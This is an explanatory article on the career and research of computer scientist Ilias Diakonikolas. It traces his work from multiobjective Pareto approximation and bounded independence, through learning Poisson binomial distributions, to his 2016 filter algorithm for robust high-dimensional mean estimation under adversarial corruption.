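# Ilias Diakonikolas: career and research, from a Columbia doctorate to a Wisconsin professorship

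## Athens and the Columbia doctorate, to 2010

Ilias Diakonikolas is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he holds the Sheldon B. Lubar professorship. He designs algorithms that learn from large data sets and proves how well they perform, a subject that his university profile, UW Madison's *Ilias Diakonikolas*, calls "the algorithmic foundations of massive data sets". He is best known for a 2016 result on estimating from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. dblp's *Ilias Diakonikolas*, his page in the main bibliography of computer science, dates his posts as follows:

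- 2004–2010: Columbia University, New York
- 2010–2012: University of California, Berkeley
- 2012–2015: University of Edinburgh
- 2016–2019: University of Southern California (USC), Los Angeles
- since 2019: University of Wisconsin–Madison

In this field, an algorithm is "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. With 100 items, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish in a practical amount of time. His doctoral work is about running time, while his later work also involves two quantities that describe data. Dimension is the number of measurements recorded for each data point, so a medical record with twenty test results has dimension twenty. Sample complexity is the number of data points a method needs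 to reach a given accuracy. For example, an opinion poll needs roughly a thousand respondents to come within three percentage points of the true figure.

Almost all of his papers have several authors, and the order of the names says little about who did what. Mathematicians traditionally list authors alphabetically because, as the American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015) explains, joint ideas grow out of long discussions and seldom belong to one person. Theoretical computer science has the same custom. The theorist Lance Fortnow objected to it in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *Ordering Authors* (2003), on the ground that co-authors rarely contribute equally. He had once broken the rule to put a graduate student first, and regretted it, because the change only confused people who cited the paper. A surname in D therefore puts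 Diakonikolas first on a great many papers without making him their lead author. (Some recent machine learning papers with his students do depart from the alphabet.)

Diakonikolas earned a diploma in electrical and computer engineering from the National Technical University of Athens, according to the biography in Georgia Tech's *SCS Visitor Seminar*. He then took a doctorate in computer science at Columbia under Mihalis Yannakakis, partly on a fellowship from the Alexander S. Onassis Foundation. Yannakakis had earned a diploma from the same Athens university in 1975. According to Columbia Engineering's *Mihalis Yannakakis*, he spent more than two decades at Bell Laboratories, then worked briefly at Avaya and then Stanford before joining Columbia in 2004, the year dblp gives for Diakonikolas's start there. Yannakakis won the Knuth Prize, one of the main honors in theoretical computer science,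 in 2005.

Diakonikolas's dissertation, *Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, is dated 2011, but dblp lists his time at Columbia as ending in 2010. Columbia's record of the dissertation does not give a date for the degree.

### Trade-offs with too many answers

The dissertation opens with the example of driving from New York to Boston. A driver cares about time, distance and the number of turns, and usually no route is best on all three. Combining the objectives into one formula requires an exchange rate, such as dollars per minute. People seldom know their own rate before they have seen the options, and two drivers may have different ones. Researchers therefore look for the Pareto set, which contains each solution for which no other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Any driver who prefers less time and less cost can find a best route in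 that set.

The Pareto set can be too large to list, as in this example adapted from a proof in the dissertation. A road has n legs, with a choice of two lanes on each. On the first leg, one lane adds a dollar and the other adds a minute. On the second leg the choice is between two dollars and two minutes, on the third between four and four, doubling each time. The extra dollars and extra minutes add up to the same total on every route, so saving a dollar always means losing a minute, and no route beats another. All 2ⁿ routes therefore belong to the Pareto set, and no two have the same combination of dollars and minutes. Ten legs give 1,024 routes and thirty give more than a billion, although the whole map fits on a page. No algorithm can list such a set in polynomial time, because writing out the answer takes too long.

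Approximation avoids this problem. An approximate Pareto set, or ε-Pareto set, is a collection of solutions such that, for every possible solution, some member of the collection is at most a factor 1+ε worse on every objective. In 2000 Christos Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had proved that a fairly small one always exists when the number of objectives is fixed. For example, suppose the two objectives are travel time and cost, travel times range from 1 to 1,000,000, and ε = 0.1. If each band of travel times ends at 1.1 times the value where it begins, 145 bands cover the range. The cheapest route in each band takes at most 1.1 times as long as any other route in that band and costs no more, so 145 routes are enough, however many exist. The number of bands grows with the number of digits in the data rather than with the size of the numbers. Finding the routes still requires a suitable polynomial-time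 subroutine for the particular problem.

Still, few travelers want to read through 145 routes, and a doctor choosing a radiation plan can study only a handful. Diakonikolas studied how close an algorithm can come to the smallest ε-Pareto set.

In an example with three routes, again with ε = 0.1, route A takes 100 minutes and costs $10, B takes 105 minutes and costs $9.50, and C takes 150 minutes and costs $5. No route is both faster and cheaper than another, so all three are in the Pareto set. But A is faster than B and its price is within 10% of B's, so A and C together form an ε-Pareto set. B and C also form one. No single route is enough, because A and B each cost much more than 10% above C's price, and C takes much more than 10% longer than A. An instance has only one Pareto set but can have many ε-Pareto sets. On larger instances, some of these are tiny and others huge, even when no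 member is redundant.

### The factor-2 algorithm

Sergei Vassilvitskii and Yannakakis had already shown how to find, for two objectives, an ε-Pareto set at most three times as large as the smallest. They had also shown that three is the best possible factor for an algorithm that must work on every problem that can be approximated efficiently. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2008), in *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems*, reduced the factor to two for a large class of problems that includes shortest paths, spanning trees (sets of links that connect a whole network without loops), knapsack problems and many scheduling problems. They had presented a first version at a workshop in 2007.

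These problems all have a subroutine that puts a hard limit on one objective and nearly optimizes the other. For example, it might find a route that takes at most two hours and costs close to the minimum. If the subroutine were exact, a simple sweep would find the smallest set. With the three routes, the sweep starts from the cheapest, C, at $5. It allows 10% more, $5.50, and finds the fastest route within that budget, which is C again, so it keeps C. C covers every route that needs at least 150/1.1, or about 136, minutes. The cheapest of the faster routes is B, at $9.50. Allowing 10% more raises the budget to $10.45, and the fastest route within it is A. The sweep keeps A, and no routes remain to be covered.

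For shortest paths, though, the exact subroutine would have to solve an NP-hard problem. Most theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such a problem, because it would yield one for thousands of others on which decades of effort have failed. The subroutine therefore has to be approximate, with an error factor of 1+δ. When it returns a minimum price of $9.50, the true minimum may be slightly lower, so the sweep has to allow less than the full 10% to be safe. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis constructed cases in which this cautious sweep keeps 3k−1 solutions when k would be enough, which is hardly better than the old factor of three.

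Their remedy was to move part of the error from one objective to the other. A second subroutine, which they obtained from the first by binary search, takes a budget and returns a route at least as fast as any route within the budget, though it may exceed the budget by a factor of up to 1+δ. The sweep uses the first subroutine to find the next cheap route and the second to find the fast route that it keeps. They chose δ, roughly a third of ε, so that (1+δ)³ is at most 1+ε, which keeps the accumulated error within the tolerance. The proof compares the output with a smallest set, ordered from slow to fast. By the time the algorithm has kept 2i routes, it has moved at least as far toward the fast end as the i-th route of the smallest set. If the smallest set has k routes, the algorithm keeps at most 2k and calls its subroutines about 4k times.

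No efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below two for shortest paths or spanning trees, unless P = NP. The proof uses a road like the one with the doubling surcharges, but with surcharges proportional to an arbitrary list of whole numbers. Every route again has the same sum of cost and time, and the surcharges are scaled so that the cheapest and fastest routes together always suffice. A single route suffices only if it lies exactly halfway between those two, and such a route exists only if the list splits into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether a list splits this way is NP-hard. An algorithm with a guarantee below two would have to return one route whenever one is enough, so it would solve this problem.

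That argument alone does not rule out an algorithm that is never more than one route over the minimum. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis ruled it out by putting k rescaled copies of the road side by side, far enough apart that no route in one copy covers a route in another. The smallest set then has either k or 2k members, and telling the two cases apart is just as hard.

The results are weaker for three objectives. Vassilvitskii and Yannakakis had shown that no constant factor is possible in general unless the algorithm is allowed a looser tolerance than the set it is measured against. With that allowance, the dissertation gives a large constant factor for three objectives and, for more than three, a factor that grows with the logarithm of the optimum.

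### Convex trade-offs and the Chord algorithm

Sometimes a mixture of solutions is as good as a single solution. A commuter who takes route A on half of all days and route C on the rest averages 125 minutes and $7.50. In linear programming, where the objectives and constraints are all linear, a mixture of two solutions is itself a solution, so an ε-Pareto set contains more solutions than necessary. If a fourth route, D, takes 125 minutes and costs $7.50, an ε-Pareto set now needs three members, because neither A nor C is within 10% of D in both time and price. But an equal mixture of A and C matches D exactly, and nine days of A to one of C matches B.

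For this setting Diakonikolas proposed the approximate convex Pareto set, a collection of solutions whose mixtures come within a factor 1+ε of every solution on every objective. It can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest ε-Pareto set. For example, when every trade-off lies on a straight line, the two endpoints are enough, but an ε-Pareto set may need many points between them.

The dissertation also shows that an algorithm can build such a set in polynomial time if and only if it can efficiently minimize weighted sums of the objectives, at least approximately. This condition is useful because practitioners already optimize a weighted sum, change the weights and connect the resulting points. For two objectives, if the weighted optimization is exact, the dissertation's algorithms find the smallest set for continuous problems such as linear programs, and one at most twice the smallest for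 discrete problems such as shortest paths. If the optimization is only approximate, the sets are at most three times the smallest for continuous problems and six times for discrete ones.

All these guarantees concern the size of the final set, which matters most to the doctor who must study each plan. They require only that the number of optimizations be polynomial, but a single optimization may take large software a long time. Daskalakis, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2013) counted the optimizations instead in *How good is the Chord algorithm?* They had presented the work at a conference in 2010, and Diakonikolas did most of his part at Columbia.

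The Chord algorithm has been reinvented many times. Archimedes used the idea to estimate the area under a parabola, and in computer graphics it is known as the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm, which simplifies curves. For two objectives, it first optimizes each one separately to find the two ends of the trade-off curve, then draws a straight line (the chord) between them. One more optimization finds the solution that the chord represents worst, by minimizing a weighted sum of the objectives with weights taken from the chord's slope. If the error is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the new point, draws two shorter chords and repeats the search on each.

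With routes A, B and C, the chord from A to C falls by ten cents a minute. If time is valued at that rate, each route has a combined cost of $20 in time and money, so no route lies below the chord and the algorithm stops after three optimizations.

Earlier analyses had bounded the number of optimizations Chord performs for a curve of a given length. Such a bound cannot show how many of those optimizations are unnecessary, because a long curve may consist of a few straight pieces, for which a few well-chosen points would suffice. Daskalakis and colleagues compared the number of optimizations with the fewest points that could suffice for the same instance. If all objective values lie between 2⁻ᵐ and 2ᵐ, the worst-case ratio between the two grows in proportion to (m + log(1/ε)) / (log m + log log(1/ε)). This growth is nearly linear in m, the number of binary digits, so Chord runs in time polynomial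 in the input size and 1/ε whenever the weighted optimization is efficient.

They also proved that no algorithm, even a randomized one, has a constant ratio. Every algorithm has to discover the curve through its own queries, so its worst-case ratio is at least on the order of log m + log log(1/ε). On random instances, with points spread roughly evenly, Chord's expected ratio is of this same order, exponentially better than its worst case. This helps explain why such a simple method does well in practice, but only to the extent that real trade-off curves resemble the evenly scattered points the theorem assumes.

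During his doctorate, Diakonikolas also received a first honor, an honorable mention in the 2009 student paper competition of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The society's prize page, *George Nicholson Student Paper Competition*, gives his name and university but not the title of the paper.

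## Berkeley and Edinburgh, 2010 to 2015: learning distributions from samples

After Columbia, Diakonikolas spent 2010 to 2012 at the University of California, Berkeley, where, according to Georgia Tech, he was the Simons postdoctoral fellow in theoretical computer science. He then joined the faculty of the University of Edinburgh and stayed until 2015.

Much of his work in these years concerns probability rather than optimization. He studied how much randomness an algorithm needs, and how many samples it needs to learn the distribution they come from. He had begun working on both questions with Rocco Servedio, a computer scientist at Columbia, while writing his dissertation there. The first question also led to his first paper with Daniel Kane, who became his most important collaborator.

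### Random bits that are independent only in small groups

A halfspace is a classifier that labels each point by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. One example is a weighted vote, in which each voter chooses +1 or −1 and the motion passes if the weighted sum of the votes reaches a threshold. If n voters each decide by flipping a fair coin, checking all 2ⁿ combinations of votes gives the exact probability that the motion passes, but this takes far too long when n is large.

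The list can be shorter if the coins are less random. Bits are k-wise independent if any k of them behave like k independent fair coin flips. For example, flip two coins, a and b, each +1 or −1, and let the third bit be the product ab. Any two of these three bits behave like independent fair flips, although the third is determined by the other two. Standard constructions stretch roughly k·log n truly random bits into n bits that are k-wise independent. For a fixed k, a computer can run through every outcome of such a construction in polynomial time, so it needs no randomness.

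These bits can give the wrong answer. Under simple majority, a motion decided by three fair coins passes half the time. With the bits a, b and ab, it passes only when a and b are both +1, which is a quarter of the time.

In *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces* (2009), Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues proved that this error shrinks as k grows, and that the k required does not depend on the number of voters. If k is at least a constant times log²(1/ε)/ε², then k-wise independent bits change the probability of a "yes" by at most ε for every halfspace. Researchers say that such bits "fool" the halfspace. Itai Benjamini, Ori Gurel-Gurevich and Ron Peled had already shown that k must be at least about 1/(ε² log(1/ε)), even for a simple majority, so the result is close to the best possible.

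The proof uses polynomials. A polynomial of degree k contains only products of at most k bits, so its average is the same for k-wise independent bits as for fully random ones. It is therefore enough to find two such polynomials, one always above the halfspace's output and one always below it, whose averages differ from the halfspace's by at most ε. If no single weight dominates, the weighted sum nearly follows a bell curve, and the problem reduces to approximating a step function of one variable. If a few weights dominate, either the remaining weights are balanced once the bits with the dominant weights are fixed, or the large weights fall off so quickly that the bits with the largest weights almost always determine the output.

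The paper left open what happens when the boundary is curved. Diakonikolas, Kane and Nelson (2009), in *Bounded Independence Fools Degree-2 Threshold Functions*, answered this for boundaries defined by quadratic polynomials, such as circles and hyperbolas. The three posted the paper in November 2009 and presented it at a conference in 2010. dblp lists no earlier joint paper by Diakonikolas and Kane. Kane was then in Harvard's mathematics department, and Jelani Nelson was at MIT. Diakonikolas was still at Columbia, though he and Nelson did part of the work while visiting IBM's Almaden laboratory in California.

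Before the collaboration, Kane and other researchers had found a second proof for balanced halfspaces while studying streaming algorithms, which process data too large to store. Their proof smooths the step function and then approximates the smooth version by a polynomial. Diakonikolas and colleagues combined the overall plan of the halfspace paper with this smoothing, which they extended to several variables. They needed several because the values of a quadratic expression need not follow a bell curve (a square, for instance, is never negative), and neither of the earlier one-variable methods worked. They split the quadratic into three parts, p₁ − p₂ + p₃, where p₁ and p₂ are never negative and p₃ has no dominant component. The answer then depends on only three numbers, whatever n is, so they could smooth the boundary in three dimensions.

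The resulting k grows like 1/ε⁹, up to logarithmic factors, and again does not depend on n. Before this, nobody knew whether a k much smaller than n would be enough. At ε = 0.1 the bound is already about a billion, ignoring constants, which is too large for practical use. But it has theoretical consequences, for example that bounded independence is enough for the random step in the Goemans–Williamson algorithm, a well-known method for dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. At about the same time, Raghu Meka and David Zuckerman independently built generators that fool polynomial boundaries of any fixed degree. Their generators are specially designed, whereas the result with Kane and Nelson holds for any bits with enough independence. Soon afterwards, *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010) extended the original halfspace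 theorem to arbitrary combinations of several halfspaces.

Diakonikolas's work on halfspaces may also have won him an award. The Georgia Tech biography lists an IBM Research Pat Goldberg Best Paper Award but gives neither the year nor the paper. According to Technion's *Pat Goldberg Memorial 2012 to CSL Team* (2014), IBM gives this award each year to papers submitted by its own researchers. The evidence is only circumstantial, but one paper that fits is *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow parameters problem*, which Diakonikolas wrote with Anindya De, Vitaly Feldman and Servedio and presented in 2012. It concerns reconstructing a halfspace from each input's correlation with the output. Feldman worked at IBM Almaden from 2007 to 2017, according to DeepAI's *Vitaly Feldman*.

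### Counting heads from unequal coins

The other question is how many samples from an unknown probability distribution an algorithm needs to describe that distribution accurately. Diakonikolas's work on the Poisson binomial distribution shows how the answer can depend on the distribution's structure. This is the distribution of the number of heads in n independent coin flips with possibly different biases. Siméon Denis Poisson studied it in 1837, and statisticians use it in survey sampling and survival analysis.

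Daskalakis, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2011), in *Learning Poisson Binomial Distributions*, give the example of a weekly newspaper in a city of n people. Each resident independently picks up a copy with a fixed probability that differs from person to person. The manager sees only the weekly total and wants to know how likely each total is.

They measure the accuracy of the manager's estimate by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. For example, two fair coins give 0, 1 or 2 heads with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, while two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16. The average is one head in both cases, but the total variation distance is 0.18, because "exactly one head" has probability 0.50 in the first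 case and 0.68 in the second. If the manager's estimate is within ε = 0.01 of the truth, the probability it gives for any event, such as running out of copies, is off by at most one percentage point.

Daskalakis and colleagues showed that the number of samples needed does not depend on n, so a larger city does not require more data, even though it has more unknown probabilities and more possible totals. For an arbitrary distribution over N values, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to N/ε². A Poisson binomial distribution is easier to learn because it has a single peak. The statistician Lucien Birgé had already shown that about log(n)/ε³ samples are enough for any single-peaked distribution, and that in general no method can do with fewer, but that number still grows with n.

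The reason is how widely the totals spread. A resident who picks up a copy with probability p adds p(1−p) to the variance of the total, and the standard deviation σ is the square root of that variance. When σ is large, the total closely follows a bell-shaped curve that depends only on its mean and variance, with an error of at most roughly 1/σ. In a city of a million people who each pick up a copy with probability one half, σ is 500. From 10,000 observed totals, the manager can estimate the mean to within about 5 copies, or 1% of σ, which moves the curve by about 0.004 in total variation distance. In a city of 100 million, σ is 5,000 and the typical error rises to 50 copies, but that is still 1% of σ, so the estimated distribution is just as accurate. The relative error in the estimated variance also depends on the number of observations, not on the size of the city.

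When σ is small, the totals nearly always fall in a short range. If only twenty people in the city ever read the paper, the total lies between 0 and 20, however many other people live there. More generally, if σ is below about 1/ε, the width of the range depends on ε and not on n, and the manager can directly estimate how often each total in the range occurs.

The algorithm computes a candidate for each case, because it is not known in advance which one applies. It gets one candidate by running Birgé's method on a carefully chosen interval, and the other by fitting a shifted Poisson distribution to the estimated mean and variance. The shifted Poisson is close to a bell curve when σ is large. A statistical test then selects one of the two candidates. The algorithm uses about 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time nearly proportional to the size of the data.

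A second algorithm in the paper needs only about 1/ε² samples, again up to logarithmic factors. This is nearly optimal, because even distinguishing n fair coins from n coins with bias 1/2 + ε/√n takes about 1/ε² samples. The algorithm also returns a list of biases, which learning theorists call proper learning. But it is slow because it compares many candidate distributions in pairs. Its running time, (1/ε) raised to a power of order log²(1/ε), grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

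Sums of independent quantities do not always have this property. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to n if the first resident takes one copy or none, the second takes two or none, and the i-th takes i or none. A mean and a variance cannot summarize the totals in this case because the totals contain too much separate information about individual residents.

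### The 2015 improvements with Kane and Stewart

At Edinburgh, Diakonikolas obtained European funding for this research. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, records a Marie Curie Career Integration Grant at the university for algorithms that learn and test distributions. One aim was to study distributions that arise from "the aggregation of many independent simple sources of randomness", a description that fits the Poisson binomial distribution. A copy of the record, *Learning and Testing Structured Probability Distributions*, lists a grant of €100,000 running from March 2014 to February 2018. The record does not name Diakonikolas, but his 2015 papers credit a grant of this type, which is presumably the Marie Curie Fellowship in his biography.

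Diakonikolas resumed his collaboration with Kane in the same period. After their 2009 paper, dblp lists no joint work until October 2014, when they posted a paper with Vladimir Nikishkin on testing whether samples come from a given distribution. Kane had by then moved to the University of California, San Diego, and he did some of their next work while visiting Edinburgh, where Alistair Stewart was based.

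In *Optimal Learning via the Fourier Transform* (2015), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed that the newspaper problem requires (1/ε²)·√log(1/ε) samples, up to a constant factor. Their algorithm's running time is of the same order. The square-root factor is small, roughly 2 at ε = 0.01, but they proved that no algorithm can avoid it.

The Fourier transform, which describes a distribution as a combination of waves, also explains why n drops out. The transform of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their separate transforms. With 100 fair coins, a wave that repeats every four values has strength (1/√2)¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, so an algorithm can ignore it. A wave that repeats every 100 values has strength 0.95, which is too large to ignore. As the number of coins grows, the total spreads over more values, but fewer of the slow waves remain strong enough to matter, and these two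 effects balance. The algorithm estimates the strong waves from the samples and sets the others to zero.

The method also works when each source can take k values instead of two, as when residents may pick up several copies. For small enough ε, it then uses on the order of (k/ε²)·√log(1/ε) samples. An earlier algorithm that Diakonikolas published with Servedio and others in 2013 needed at least on the order of k⁹/ε⁶.

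This algorithm returns a list of waves rather than a list of biases. In November 2015, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart returned to proper learning with *Properly Learning Poisson Binomial Distributions in Almost Polynomial Time*. They had already shown that any catalog of candidates must contain at least (1/ε) to a power of order log(1/ε) of them, so searching a catalog could never run in polynomial time. They avoided the search by proving that every Poisson binomial distribution is within ε of one with only about log(1/ε) different biases. The new algorithm finds suitable biases by solving systems of polynomial inequalities, which reduces the exponent in the running time to order log log(1/ε). The title says "almost" because this exponent still grows as ε shrinks, though extremely slowly.

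The biases the algorithm returns may not resemble those of the real residents, but the manager can still use them to decide how many copies to print. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that recovering the true biases to accuracy ε can take a number of samples exponential in 1/ε, because very different sets of readers can produce almost the same totals.

All these guarantees assume that the samples come from a distribution in the class, which requires the residents to act independently. Suppose instead that in half of all weeks a big story raises everyone's probability from 0.4 to 0.6. In a city of a million, the totals then cluster around 400,000 and 600,000. No Poisson binomial distribution has two peaks, and none for a city of this size has a standard deviation above 500, so even the best fit misses about half of the weeks. More data cannot fix this error. The theorems also don't cover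 a ledger in which someone has altered some of the totals. Corrupted data of that kind became the subject of Diakonikolas's best-known work.

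## The 2016 robust estimation result and the years at USC

Diakonikolas moved from Edinburgh to the University of Southern California in 2016. That year he and five co-authors presented an efficient algorithm that estimates the mean of high-dimensional data after an adversary has replaced some of the points. They had done part of the work in Edinburgh, where Kane was visiting again.

The problem belongs to robust statistics, which John Tukey and Peter Huber founded in the 1960s to find estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are bad. Bad data can be accidental, such as mislabeled samples in a biology laboratory, or deliberate, such as fake user accounts created to mislead a system that learns from its users.

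Diakonikolas and his co-authors assume a strong adversary. Samples are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and the adversary inspects them all and replaces a fraction ε with arbitrary points. (In his earlier work, ε stood for accuracy.) The algorithm has to estimate the mean of the original distribution without knowing which points are fake. In the basic case, the clean data are Gaussian with an unknown mean and a known covariance that gives them standard deviation 1 in every direction.

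### Why simple estimates fail

A single bad point can ruin an average. In a data set of 1,000 points, moving one point by a million units moves the average by 1,000 units.

In one dimension the median solves this problem. If an adversary takes the lowest 10% of the values and moves them far to the right, the median shifts only to the 60th percentile of the clean data, which is 0.25 standard deviations from the center, however far away the fake values are. No method can avoid an error of this order, even with more data. Two bell curves with centers 0.25 standard deviations apart have a total variation distance of about 0.1, so an adversary who replaces 10% of the samples can make data from one look like data from the other. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the same limit, an error proportional to ε, applies in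 every dimension.

The obvious extension is to take the median of each coordinate separately. Each coordinate is then off by about ε, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total error in d dimensions is about ε√d. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 dimensions, the estimate can be 10 units from the true mean.

Discarding distant points does not solve the problem either. In 10,000 dimensions, a clean point typically lies about 100 units from the mean, because many small deviations add up. An adversary can therefore place 10% of the points 100 units away, all in the same direction. Together these points move the average by 10 units, though each is at an ordinary distance from the mean.

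Tukey proposed a better generalization of the median in 1975. It is a point that agrees as well as possible with the medians of the data along every direction. Its error is of order ε in any dimension, but computing it is NP-hard in general. Checking a representative set of directions takes a number of steps exponential in d. Before 2016, every known polynomial-time method had an error that grew like √d.

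### The filter

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2019) contains the full version of the 2016 result. Diakonikolas wrote it with Kane, Stewart and three researchers who were at MIT when the work began, Gautam Kamath, Jerry Li and Ankur Moitra.

Their method works because fake points can move the average far only by lining up in some direction. Suppose 10% of the points sit 10 units from the true mean, all in one direction. The average moves by 1, but the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 9.9, with 0.9 coming from the clean points and 9 from the gap between the two groups. This increase makes the fake points detectable. More generally, if a fraction ε of the points moves the average by s, those points lie about s/ε away in that direction and add roughly s²/ε to the variance. If no direction has too much variance, the average must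 be close to the true mean.

The resulting algorithm, which they call a filter, works as follows:

1. Discard points so far from the others that they cannot be clean.
2. Compute the average and the covariance of the remaining points, and find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is at most a constant times ε·log(1/ε), return the average.
4. Otherwise, look along that direction for a distance from the average beyond which there are many more points than a bell curve allows. Remove all points beyond it and return to step 2.

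In the example, the fake points are 9 units from the shifted average. A cutoff at 6 units removes all of them and fewer than one clean point in a million. In harder cases the two groups overlap, and the filter also removes some clean points. But it only uses a cutoff if roughly four times as many points lie beyond it as would in clean data, so each round removes more fake points than clean ones, and the process must eventually end.

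Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the error is at most a constant times ε·√log(1/ε), whatever the dimension. For ε = 0.1, this formula gives 0.15, ignoring the constant, compared with 10 for the coordinate-by-coordinate median in 10,000 dimensions. The algorithm needs about d/ε² points, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the number needed even with clean data. The factor √log(1/ε) arises because the adversary can also delete clean points. Deleting the most extreme ones lowers the variance, and fake points can then raise it again without being detected.

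The guarantee holds only if ε is below some small constant and the covariance is known. Without a known covariance, a variance of 9.9 might be genuine. For that case, the same paper gives a method that checks for quadratic expressions in the coordinates, rather than directions, that vary too much. This method needs on the order of d²/ε² points. The paper also covers lists of independent yes-or-no answers and some mixtures of distributions.

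Each round of the filter needs only standard linear algebra, but the number of rounds can grow with the dimension. Later algorithms avoid most of this extra computation and run in time nearly proportional to the size of the data, according to *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020).

### The simultaneous result from Georgia Tech

Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), working at Georgia Tech, independently solved much the same problem in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, and both groups presented their work at the same conference that year. They also begin by limiting the influence of very distant points. They then rank directions by variance and split the space into a low-variance half and a high-variance half. The ordinary average is accurate in the low-variance half, because a large shift there would require large variances throughout the other half. Removing the distant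 points has limited the total variance, so this can't happen. They repeat the procedure inside the high-variance half until one dimension remains, where they take the median. From 10,000 dimensions, this takes about thirteen halvings.

The following table compares the error bounds for Gaussian data with known covariance. The bounds omit constant factors, so they show how the bounds grow rather than which method would have the smallest error on a given data set.

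| Method | Error bound | ε = 0.1, d = 10,000 | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | unlimited | yes |
| Median of each coordinate | ε√d | 10 | yes |
| Tukey median | ε | 0.1 | no known algorithm |
| Lai and colleagues | ε√log d | 0.30 | yes |
| Filter | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 | yes |

The bound of Lai and colleagues still depends on the dimension, but very weakly, rising only to 0.37 at a million dimensions. Their adversary is also weaker, since it can add bad points but cannot choose which clean ones to delete. But their theorem covers many more distributions. It requires only a bound on fourth moments, which limits how often extreme values occur, while the 2016 guarantees for the filter covered specific families such as Gaussians.

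In their survey, Diakonikolas and Kane credit both papers with the first efficient robust estimators for several basic high-dimensional tasks. The two papers opened up algorithmic robust statistics, the study of efficient algorithms that give accurate estimates even when part of the data is corrupted. Diakonikolas later won the Grace Murray Hopper Award for his contributions to the field, according to ACM's *University of Wisconsin Professor Recognized for Breakthrough Techniques in Algorithm Design* (2025).

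### A barrier for efficient algorithms

The filter's error bound is slightly larger than the unavoidable error of order ε. In November 2016, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart gave strong evidence in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* that no efficient algorithm can close this gap.

Diakonikolas and colleagues studied statistical query algorithms, which have access only to averages over the distribution, not to individual data points. These averages, such as the average of the third coordinate or the share of points whose first coordinate exceeds 2, may be slightly inaccurate. Many standard machine learning methods are of this kind, and so is the filter. They proved that any such algorithm with an error of order ε needs a running time of at least d raised to a power that grows like the fourth root of log(1/ε). This power grows without limit as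 ε shrinks, so the running time is not polynomial. The filter's error is therefore the best possible, up to a constant factor, for polynomial-time algorithms of this type.

In the proof, the mean of the clean data is shifted in a single hidden direction. The adversary alters the data so that their moments in that direction (the average, the average square, the average cube and so on) match those of unshifted data up to some order m. In every perpendicular direction, the data are exactly Gaussian. An algorithm that checks only moments up to order m cannot detect the shift, and in d dimensions there are about dᵐ⁺¹ moments of order m + 1. With 10,000 dimensions and m = 3, that is 10¹⁶. Guessing directions at random does not work either, because in high dimensions almost every guess is nearly perpendicular to the hidden direction.

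The theorem does not rule out an efficient algorithm outside this class. Such algorithms exist for some other problems. One example is Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations. The barrier also depends on the adversary's power to delete clean points. If the adversary can only add points, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of order ε. The six researchers who wrote the filter paper developed this algorithm at about the same time.

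Another theorem in the paper applies to all algorithms, fast or slow. It concerns a simpler task, deciding whether the mean is zero or at least some fixed distance from zero. With clean data in d dimensions, the number of samples needed grows like √d. If the corrupted fraction is even one hundredth of that distance, the number grows like d. In 10,000 dimensions, √d is only 100. By contrast, corruption hardly changes the number of samples needed to estimate the mean.

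### Awards in 2017

Diakonikolas received three awards in his second year at USC. In March 2017, USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, announced that he was one of 16 computer scientists to win a Sloan Research Fellowship that year, worth $60,000 over two years. He also received a Google Faculty Research Award in 2017. The third was a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's (NSF) top honor for junior faculty. According to *Four USC Viterbi Professors Win 2017 NSF CAREER Awards* (Abrams, 2017), he received $540,000 to develop new algorithms for learning and testing probabilistic models. His papers from these years acknowledge the grant as award CCF-1652862.

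By then he was an assistant professor and held the Andrew and Erna Viterbi Early Career Chair. Stewart had followed him to USC as a postdoctoral researcher. Diakonikolas described his aim at the time as "general methods that work for broad families of data sets".

### Tests on synthetic and genetic data

The theorems left open whether the filter was useful in practice. In 1997 Huber had complained that the robust methods then available could not handle even a medium-sized regression problem with 2,000 rows and 50 columns. The six authors took up this complaint in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, first presented in 2017 (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018). They reduced the number of samples their analysis of the filter required and extended the method to any distribution with bounded variance, with an error of order √ε.

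The original algorithm's cutoff for outliers was too conservative, and in many realistic settings a direct implementation removed none. Diakonikolas and his coauthors therefore had the program adjust the cutoff until it discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected number of corrupted points. This requires at least a rough estimate of how much of the data is corrupted.

In the first experiment they generated Gaussian data in 100 to 400 dimensions and made 10% of the points fake. At 400 dimensions they used 400,000 points. They compared each method's error with the error from averaging only the clean points, which is roughly the best a method could do even if it identified every fake point. The filter almost matched this benchmark. The errors of the plain average, simple pruning and two other standard methods grew with the dimension. The algorithm of Lai and colleagues also did well, though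 its error was somewhat larger than the filter's.

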